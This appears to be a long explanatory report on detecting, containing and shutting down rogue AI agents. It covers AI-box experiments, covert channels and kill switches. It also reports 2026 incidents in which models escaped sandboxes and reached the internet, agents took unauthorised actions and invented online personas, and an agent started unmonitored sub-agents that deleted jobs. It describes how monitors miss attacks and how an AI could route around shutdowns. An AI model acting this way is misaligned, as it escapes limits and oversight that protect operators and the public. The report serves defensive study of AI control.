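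Agents that are failing also tend to repeat themselves. The software around the Virginia researchers' model tracked repeated types of command and dead ends to keep the agent from getting stuck in a loop. Both the repetition and the dead ends were easy to find in the agent's command log, even though its commands differed between runs. The researchers therefore think defenders should look at sequences of actions as well as search for known malicious code.

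They haven't tested repetition as a way to detect attacks. They already knew which commands came from the agent, while a defender would have to pick them out from everyone else's. Better models will also fail less often and so repeat themselves less. For now, defenders still have many failures to look for, since even Guan and colleagues' worm failed in more than half of its attempts to take over a machine.

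An agent is harder to tell from ordinary software that behaves similarly. Agents and software installers, for example, both connect to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis call a program a *behavioural twin* if it works just like an agent but contacts a service unrelated to AI. They tested 12 agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads on a Windows computer, five times each. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also considered which service a program contacted and what software the computer had, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

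This was a small test on one computer, with agents the researchers had built themselves. An agent using a local model would also not contact an outside AI service, so the detector would lose some of its best evidence and have to rely more on the software and settings it found on the machine.

Even a company that makes AI models can miss an agent in its own systems. rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check.

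### Traffic inside the site

A program has to connect to other machines to spread to them, and defenders can watch those connections even when no traffic leaves the internal network. Guan and colleagues' worm would have added a lot of internal traffic, because copies on machines without a GPU would have had to send their queries to the model over the network. It also spread slowly enough for a defender who noticed the traffic to act. A program that only erases records on a server it can already reach would produce much less internal traffic.

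The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US electricity grid, has decided that utilities need to monitor their internal traffic as well as their boundaries. It found that their systems remained "vulnerable to attacks that bypass network perimeter-based security controls" (quoted by the security company Industrial Defender). In 2025, FERC approved a standard for internal monitoring. FERC (2025) clarified that the standard covers some traffic outside the protected boundary, but not a utility's whole network.

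Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that the regulator approved an expanded version of the standard in August 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, certain control centres do not have to start complying until October 2028 under the 2025 timetable, and everyone else has two more years.

Defenders can also place decoys inside a site, such as a fake server that no employee has a reason to use, so any connection to it gives them good reason to investigate. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoys to identify the AI model behind an attack. A decoy might require a written record of a change before releasing a password, and different models write such records in recognisably different ways. Using only the traces left on the decoys, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

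Knowing which model an agent uses would help a defender decide which link to cut. If only the model's developer runs it, the agent depends on a hosted model, and the defender can look for that connection and warn the provider. An open-weight model could be running anywhere, including on the site. The method would be less reliable for models outside the 15, and a defender learns nothing from a decoy that the agent never connects to.

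### Signs in the physical process

When a program could damage equipment, defenders can monitor the equipment directly. At Natanz, a separate sensor could have recorded Stuxnet's changes to the centrifuge rotors' speed even if Stuxnet sent nothing out of the plant. The sensor would have needed its own connection to the people watching it, because they couldn't trust readings that passed through an infected computer.

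They would also have needed to choose the right measurement. Iran's centrifuges often broke even without sabotage, so counting broken machines was a poor way to detect an attack. Rotor speed was better because engineers knew what it should be. According to Security Affairs, the attack on the energy sites in Poland cut off communication with the grid operator and blocked remote control, but electricity production continued. Someone who watched only electricity output would have seen nothing wrong.

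This kind of monitoring usually detects harm that has already started, so it is most useful when the harm is slow. Stuxnet's makers spread the damage over months to avoid suspicion, which would also have given the plant's engineers months to find the cause. A program that erases customer records could finish before anyone could respond to the first missing record.

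## Can a capable AI be kept in a box?

The hostile programs described so far were intruders, and defenders tried to cut them off from the people who sent them. A box, by contrast, is for people's own AI. They want its answers, so they stay in contact with it and try to block every other way it could affect the world. Cutting off an operator removes only a source of orders, but a box has to prevent harm whether the plan came from an operator, a script or the AI itself.

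A boxed AI can also act through the people who read its output. Suppose the firm in the office example asks a boxed AI to review its customer database. The AI runs on a machine with no network connection and can only show text on a screen, so it can't delete anything on the server. Its report recommends a clean-up command, and an employee with permission to delete files runs it on the server, erasing the records.

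### Keeping a program from leaking

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described an early version of the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He was writing about shared computers, where a customer might run confidential data through someone else's program but not want the program to pass the data to that person. Lampson asked how to confine the program so that it could send information only to the customer.

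Lampson listed several ways the data could get out. The program could save it in a file for its owner, or store it until the owner next used the program. It could hide the data in the bill, which the owner had to see. It could also signal by varying how heavily it used the computer, because another program on the same machine would detect the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of route a *covert channel*, one that nobody designed to carry information.

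A program that can't contact any other program can't leak information, but it also can't do much on a shared computer. Lampson proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what the program could put into each channel. For example, charging a flat fee would prevent the program from leaking information through the bill. The computer's operating system would enforce these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson accepted that this could be inefficient, and that customers who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit its rate. Anthropic applies the same idea to model weights by limiting outbound bandwidth.

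Lampson put no limit on what the program could output to the customer, because the customer was the person he wanted to protect. But a capable AI's easiest way to escape confinement may be through the customer.

### The gatekeeper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks advanced systems could be extremely dangerous, tried to show that a confined AI could persuade a person to release it. He was answering people who thought developers could keep an AI in sealed hardware and talk to it until they were sure it was safe. *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002) reports two text conversations in which Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could release it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could keep refusing. Both volunteers had said beforehand that an AI could not persuade them, and both let it out.

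Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered to bet thousands of dollars. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he reported that he had won one and lost two. That makes three releases in five games, far too few to estimate how often people give in (the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%). Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the same arguments would work on someone guarding a real AI. The gatekeepers risked some money, but they knew the "AI" was a person.

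The games are still good evidence against relying on a gatekeeper's confidence, since both volunteers in 2002 were confident. Developers can make the gatekeeper's job easier, for instance by requiring several people to approve a release. But there is no reason to run the AI unless somebody eventually uses what it writes, and the employee in the office example did the damage without deciding to let anything out.

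### Simulated worlds and question-answering machines

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a more thorough kind of box in *The Singularity* (2010), his paper on what might happen if AI systems began to design ever more intelligent successors. He suggested that people first build such systems inside simulated worlds and watch how they behave before having any contact with them. In what he called a *leakproof singularity*, no information would cross the boundary in either direction. The systems could not affect the outside world or learn about the people watching, whom they might otherwise try to influence.

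Chalmers recognised that nobody could completely seal off a simulated world and still benefit from it. People who watch the simulation learn from it and act on what they learn, so it affects them. If they learned nothing, the system might be safe, but there would be no point in building it.

Today's leading models don't meet the other half of Chalmers's condition either. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which covers psychology, computer security and published plans for putting AI in boxes. A developer can disconnect the model from the world, but it has already learned a great deal about the people outside the box.

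*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an *Oracle AI*, which only answers questions. The paper considers isolating the AI physically, restricting the form of its answers, resetting it between questions so that it cannot pursue a plan over several conversations, and giving it goals that leave it no reason to escape. It finds problems with these methods and concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

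An Oracle that must choose each answer from *n* options can send out at most log₂ *n* bits per answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 1,000 options carries at most about ten. A one-megabyte program contains eight million bits, so an Oracle that could only answer yes or no would need at least eight million answers to pass it to someone outside.

But even a one-bit answer can do a lot of harm if enough depends on it. If the AI falsely answers "yes" when asked whether a new drug is safe, many people could die. Restricting the answers prevents the AI from sending out a copy of itself in a short conversation, but it doesn't limit what people do with an answer they believe.

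People are safer when they can check an answer without trusting the AI. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, no matter how the AI found it. No comparable check exists for advice on how to run a company or respond to an epidemic. But people would often want a very capable AI's help with questions whose answers they could not judge themselves.

### A box for testing

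In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had the more limited aim of finding a container in which developers could safely test an AI whose abilities and goals they didn't yet know. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that testing such a system before using it, as careful developers would, might itself be dangerous. The AI might copy itself onto the internet, persuade staff to do something harmful, or tamper with the test.

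An AI that can tamper with its own test score can stay in the box throughout the test and still get its developers to release it. An AI that recognises a test and behaves better than usual could also mislead them, without changing the score. A box used for testing therefore has to protect the results as well as the outside world.

Babcock and colleagues took an approach closer to ordinary engineering than Chalmers's simulated worlds. They set out what a container would need to do, which existing security tools could help, and where those tools were weak. Five years later, another group argued that no amount of engineering could fully contain a sufficiently intelligent AI.

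### The argument from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that total containment is impossible in principle. They considered a procedure that would examine a program before it ran and block it if it would harm people. They proved that no such procedure can give the right answer for every program.

Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then use H to write another program, C, that takes the text of any program as input. C runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs "stops", C runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops. When C is given its own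 text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about C.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always determines correctly whether a program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in a way that hurts nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
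3. HaltHarm will harm people if T stops on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its harmful step.
4. Using Harm to check HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof holds no matter how fast the checking computer is. But it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program, and developers who want to contain one AI don't need that. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints one word can see that it will stop.

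Researchers can also prove useful facts about much more complicated programs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues described a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. They had to assume that the hardware and some of the supporting software worked correctly. Turing's result didn't prevent this because they were proving something about one program, which they had written with the proof in mind.

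A checker can also be useful without deciding every case. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. Such a checker would let no harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones.

A box can also work without anyone predicting what the program inside will do. The proof depends on HaltHarm being able to hurt people once T has stopped. On a machine that can't affect anybody, HaltHarm is harmless whether or not T stops, so the proof doesn't apply. The developers would instead have to show that this one machine is sealed. Once a person reads the output, the program can affect that person, and the difficulty returns.

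The argument does have some force against AI agents that write and run their own code. In principle, such an agent could write any program, including HaltHarm, so nobody can build a checker that approves all of its harmless code and blocks all of its harmful code. Developers have to accept some mistakes, and if they want the checker to err only by blocking harmless code, they lose some of the agent's useful work.

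For a particular model, the practical obstacle is more serious than the theorem. Klein and colleagues checked their code against a precise specification. No one has written a comparable specification of "harms nobody", or knows how to prove that a model with trillions of parameters meets one.

### Isolation against usefulness

Letting an AI read more, change more and talk to more people makes it more useful, but also gives it more ways to do harm. Lampson's customer faced a small version of this tradeoff, since the safest program was one that could contact nothing else. Writers on boxing disagree mainly about how much usefulness to give up, and for how long.

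Armstrong and colleagues explored a compromise called an Oracle, an AI that answers questions but can't act. Babcock and colleagues focused on isolating an AI during tests, which gives up less but leaves developers to decide when the AI has passed. Gwern Branwen (2016), an independent writer, doubted that a compromise like the Oracle would last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that can act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise, partly because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow. If Branwen is right, companies will open the box for commercial reasons, without the AI having to persuade anyone.

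*How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 that level of access was routine, and Anthropic's developers were more productive because of it. The company divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. It thinks better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but more capable agents can do more damage.

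Overall risk rises if the damage from each failure grows faster than failures become rarer. For example, if failures became ten times rarer but each did twenty times as much damage, total damage would double on average. A company might still accept this if the agents' work had become much more valuable, but people outside the company would share the damage without necessarily sharing the benefit.

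An agent can also cause trouble through access that its developers deliberately left open. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. These included an attempt to win the approval of an open-source project's maintainer. Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) adds that agents in AISI's tests invented online personas. Bhushan argues that the agents didn't need to escape, because they could already do more than the testers meant to authorise. Some agents tried to influence real people without being told to, which matters for the argument about gatekeepers.

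### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached another company's systems. OpenAI had been running the tests partly to decide what safeguards the models would need. Babcock and colleagues had feared something similar, that a test could itself be dangerous.

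OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the new rules. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment on a computer. OpenAI also redesigned its controls so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

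OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and they pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, which would make escape attempts less likely.

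During the summer OpenAI also paused some *reinforcement learning* for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. It was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident. It had also found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety policy.

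In another breach a month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again in September. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of that pause to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further change, that developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

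In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making AI behave as intended), monitoring, and internet security. A stored copy lets a model read about the world without being able to change it. In Chalmers's terms, OpenAI still lets information into the box but tries to stop the model's actions from getting out.

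OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. They also found new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate, which is much the same problem Lampson described in 1973. By November this testing was continual, and OpenAI had added a central system for halting a model's output.

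These changes delayed OpenAI's research and required more computing power. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold then. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The strict isolation applies to research, when OpenAI knows least about a model, and not to its products, which customers can still connect to the internet.

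### Poor engineering or a limit of boxing?

Some evidence suggests that better engineering could have prevented the July incident. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards from its public products to the tests, and it was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on them. The company later found that the current version of that monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into the other company's systems. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

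Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticised OpenAI's security team in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). A team inside the company saw a warning sign in late May but, Green writes, did nothing about it. When OpenAI responded in early July, it rebuilt the affected system without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. On either account, the failure was partly organisational, and a company can correct that without any advance in AI research.

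Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, also told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI had relied on a single assessment made at the start of the test. He thought the company should do a new assessment each time the model gained access to more tools during a long task, because that access can create new risks. Anthropic's incidents that summer were even more clearly within the operator's control, since they resulted from a misconfiguration and the models did not technically escape, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes.

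Other evidence suggests that boxing gets harder as models improve. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before July, but the models got out through flaws nobody had known about. Installing every available fix does not rule out such flaws. The September breach happened while OpenAI was still strengthening its controls. In October, its testing agents were still finding ways out of machines it had hardened.

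The security company Trail of Bits tested an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity work in an ordinary virtual machine, and the model escaped often enough to convince the tester that the machine could not contain it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted this conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and wrote that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work". The tester explained that a virtual machine has too many parts an agent can attack, and that even a display adds more. Removing features makes the machine safer but less useful, and isolation is likely to require removing more of them as models get better at finding flaws.

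These findings are compatible. Engineers can fix any flaw they know about, but they have to find it before the model inside does. OpenAI's use of its strongest models as testers helps, but it may work less well when a new model is better at finding flaws than any of the testers. A company that trains ever more capable models will regularly face this problem. Training without live internet access also helps because the model has fewer outside links to exploit, so containment depends less on each piece of software being free of flaws.

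Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say the safety community largely treats the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. If the main problem was security, developers should concentrate on building better boxes, but if it was alignment, a better box mostly gives them more time to train models that don't try to get out.

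Both approaches depend on developers noticing when something goes wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but Verma objects that they can't contain activity they don't detect. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models first gained unauthorized internet access in May, and the company did not connect their activity to the break-in until 20 July. The absence of known escapes is therefore weak evidence that a box is secure, unless its developers can show that they would have noticed an escape.

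## What stops a system that its operator can no longer reach?

An order to stop, like an order to attack, has to travel over a link, so cutting the link may take away the operator's only means of stopping the system.

Whether the system stops depends on how its builders planned for lost contact. If they designed it to run until it receives a stop order, it keeps going when the link breaks, but if they designed it to need continued permission, it shuts down. An operator can control both designs equally well while the link works. WannaCry worked like the first design, because it kept going unless it got an answer from outside.

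Shutting down isn't always safe. A drone that switched itself off in the air would fall on whatever was below, so many consumer drones fly home or land when they lose radio contact.

### What US policy requires of weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that perform some functions without human control. It distinguishes *semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, from *autonomous* weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone activates them.

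The 2012 directive included a rule on "degraded or lost communications" for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, such as armed drones. A drone that lost contact was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The rule didn't require the drone to stop, so it could still attack a target selected before the link failed, even if its operator had since changed their mind.

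In January 2023, the Department of Defense reissued the directive as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), without the sentence about lost communications. The department described the core of the directive as unchanged in a news item that survives as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The 2023 rules leave out the 2012 sentence on what designers should do about a broken link, but the omission probably matters less than it seems to. Under the 2012 rules, a drone that chose new targets after losing contact could go into service if three senior officials approved it. Under the 2023 rules, such a drone would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with an autonomous mode also need senior approval. Neither version bans such a drone, and both let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in urgent cases.

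Another rule remains, slightly stricter than before. A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commanders intended and, since 2023, within the area they intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from its operator. A weapon that has lost contact can't get that input, so it must end the attack. This limit works without contact, but only if the designers have set the time and area narrowly enough.

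Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions of the directive and found that the new one still lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but they don't have to eliminate such failures. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

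The Pentagon's definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan argued for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Both versions of the directive exclude cyber capabilities, so if US forces launched a program like Stuxnet, the directive would not require them to give it a time limit or any means of recall.

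Jamming can also encourage an enemy to build weapons that don't need a link. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer drones, and drone makers have responded with models that can complete an attack on a chosen target after the signal drops. The US directive would generally count such a drone as semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the target. Jamming can protect the target when a drone depends on its pilot, but if the drone can finish the attack by itself, jamming may only prevent the pilot from aborting when a civilian comes into view.

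### Stops that builders set in advance

The simplest way to stop a system that has lost its link is to build in an expiry date. The system needs only a working clock, but its builders have to guess how long it should run and can't shorten that time in an emergency. Hostile builders sometimes include a date for their own reasons, as Stuxnet's makers did, but a builder who wants to do as much damage as possible has no reason to set one.

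A renewable permission is more flexible. It lets the system run for a limited time, and the system has to renew it to keep running. The operator can stop the system by refusing to renew the permission, and a broken link has the same effect.

How soon the system stops depends on how long each permission lasts. If permissions last 30 days and the link breaks at a random moment, the system will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. With one-hour permissions, it would stop within an hour. But a two-hour fault in the renewal service would then shut down every system that relied on it, perhaps including some in hospitals, and an attacker could cause such a fault.

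The developer or operator has to build in the permission check and keep the renewal service running. Hostile builders would normally leave the check out because it would give defenders another link to cut. They can also remove somebody else's check if they control the software that contains it. For example, a company could require its own agents to renew their permission every hour, but someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can write a scaffold without that requirement.

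Some researchers have therefore proposed building the check into the chip. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. The chip's manufacturer would build in the check, so it could stop a hostile program whether or not the program's author cooperated. If the licences expired, cutting a machine off from the network would eventually stop a model running on it, because the chip could not get a new licence.

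Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge AI chip, or a hostile buyer could look for chips without it. Chips already in use would presumably keep working unless their owners replaced them. The proposal would also do little about a small model that can run on an ordinary computer without a cutting-edge chip, like the one in the Virginia experiment.

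A chip licence would also have to cover *inference*, the running of a trained model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2025) points out that rules about training become less relevant once a dangerous system exists, and governments would then have to concentrate on inference. A chip that needed a licence only for large training runs would not stop anyone from running a copy of a finished model.

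### Stopping a program by stopping the computer

Whoever owns the computers can stop a program without relying on it to respond to commands, by cutting the power or denying the program computing time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for doing this across the company's research computers. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and it covers training, evaluation and data processing.

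Control Room stops a job by withholding permission to continue. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the models checks for this permission when a job requests more output. To stop a job, OpenAI's monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The software then refuses the job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a *cache*, which stores permissions temporarily so that the software doesn't have to look them up each time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

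If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it works again. A model therefore can't keep itself running by attacking Control Room. But one fault could also halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, because Control Room covers every job in it. A company can probably accept this risk more easily in a laboratory than in a product that customers rely on, and OpenAI uses other methods to take its public models offline.

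The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring software triggers the shutdown. Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous job could run for just over half an hour after a serious alert. But OpenAI stops a training job automatically if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI also expects AI models to handle most of its security operations in future, including defending against other models.

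Automatic shutdown saves time only if the monitors notice the problem, and a test of Anthropic's monitoring suggests they may not. Axios reports that the company tested its system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed. The system missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them every time. The research group METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several weaknesses new to Anthropic, which has since fixed some of them. These results appeared alongside Anthropic's risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they may not describe the company's current monitoring.

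Halting a model's output may also leave some of its work running. Suppose an agent has written a script to delete files and started it on another machine. The script needs nothing more from the model, so it would keep deleting files until it finished or someone stopped it separately. The model could no longer correct the script or decide what to do next.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That would help with hosted models, but a company can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

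### An AI spread across the world

If a program has spread to thousands of computers, its maker may own none of them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers responses to a *rogue AI*, meaning one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended. In the extreme case the paper covers, the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can keep itself running without human help, and threatens large numbers of people or the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks only at responses that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

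Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it and finds that a capable AI might be able to get around all of them.

| Method | What the United States would have to do | How the AI might still communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to one another | Gain control of nearly all the largest network providers at once, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
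| Shut down the main servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Take control of the 12 organisations that run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the country | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points by hand | Get thousands of people to act at hundreds of sites around the world | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

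Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be the most manageable target for a shutdown, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the information, so most website names would probably go on working for about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed and do without the system, which exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers.

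Disconnecting equipment by hand would be harder. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, because it is so concentrated. Vermeer thinks the AI could probably still send some data by other routes, so the shutdown would slow its communication rather than stop it.

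Shutting down the internet would cause serious harm, because people use it to run payments, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and armed forces. Vermeer also stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and that people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Copies with their own local models could keep running on the machines they had already reached. The owners of those machines and others nearby would find it harder to download patches that might stop the copies from spreading across local networks.

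The most drastic option would be to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse inside about tenfold, and many data centres might offer similar protection. The pulses could damage electricity supplies more than the computers running the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

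Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself onto computers to use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and the other would find the rogue AI and delete it. Defenders could run the deleting tool on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could capture, which might give the tool an important advantage. But a tool with enough freedom to win might be hard to control, and a tightly restricted one might lose.

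Ideally, the makers of such a tool would build in a stop so that they could remove it after the crisis. Vermeer points out that the rogue AI might discover this stop and use it to disable the tool. Builders of ordinary systems face the same problem, because an enemy who can forge a stop order or block a renewal can switch off a system its owner still needs.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative, and concludes that existing methods probably can't be relied on to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide. The paper is a preliminary study of a system far more capable than the ones in the 2026 experiments. It leaves out anything that would need long negotiations with other countries, so its conclusion applies to a government that has made no plans before the emergency.

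Governments could prepare many more options by agreeing on them in advance, as Vermeer recommends. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also advises developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the president's national security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to respond internationally. A government that had not prepared to identify the source of an attack might lose time doing so while the agents continued to spread.

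### Taking away what the program needs

Vermeer left out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, but thinks they would probably be critical to any overall response. They matter far more to most organisations, which will never face a worldwide rogue AI. None of these measures requires sending the hostile program an order.

The most direct measure is to isolate an infected machine from the rest of the site. This is more useful than closing the site's outside connection because it cuts the program off from other targets as well as from its operator. But someone has to identify the machine first, and the program can still damage files stored on it. If those files matter, switching the machine off may be safer, provided the program can't restart when the machine does.

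Patching removes a flaw the program could use, which protects machines it hasn't reached. Patching alone doesn't remove the program from machines already infected or correct weak passwords and settings, which the 2026 worm also found.

Defenders can also withdraw the passwords and keys that a program uses. A server that no longer accepts a password will reject the program wherever it is running, even if nobody knows which machine that is. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product based on this idea, called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it blocks the credentials an agent needs, and that an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for systems that enforce the block. An agent that had stolen a separate password for another server could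 still use it there.

To remove a program that spreads by itself, defenders have to clean machines faster than it infects new ones. Suppose it has infected 100 machines and each infects one more every ten days, causing about 10 new infections a day. If staff clean 8 machines a day, the outbreak grows by about 2 machines a day. If they also patch half of the machines it could have spread to, new infections fall to about 5 a day and the outbreak begins to shrink by about 3 a day. They still have to find every infected machine, because an infected laptop that was switched off during the clean-up can restart the outbreak when its owner reconnects it, if any machine on the network is still vulnerable.
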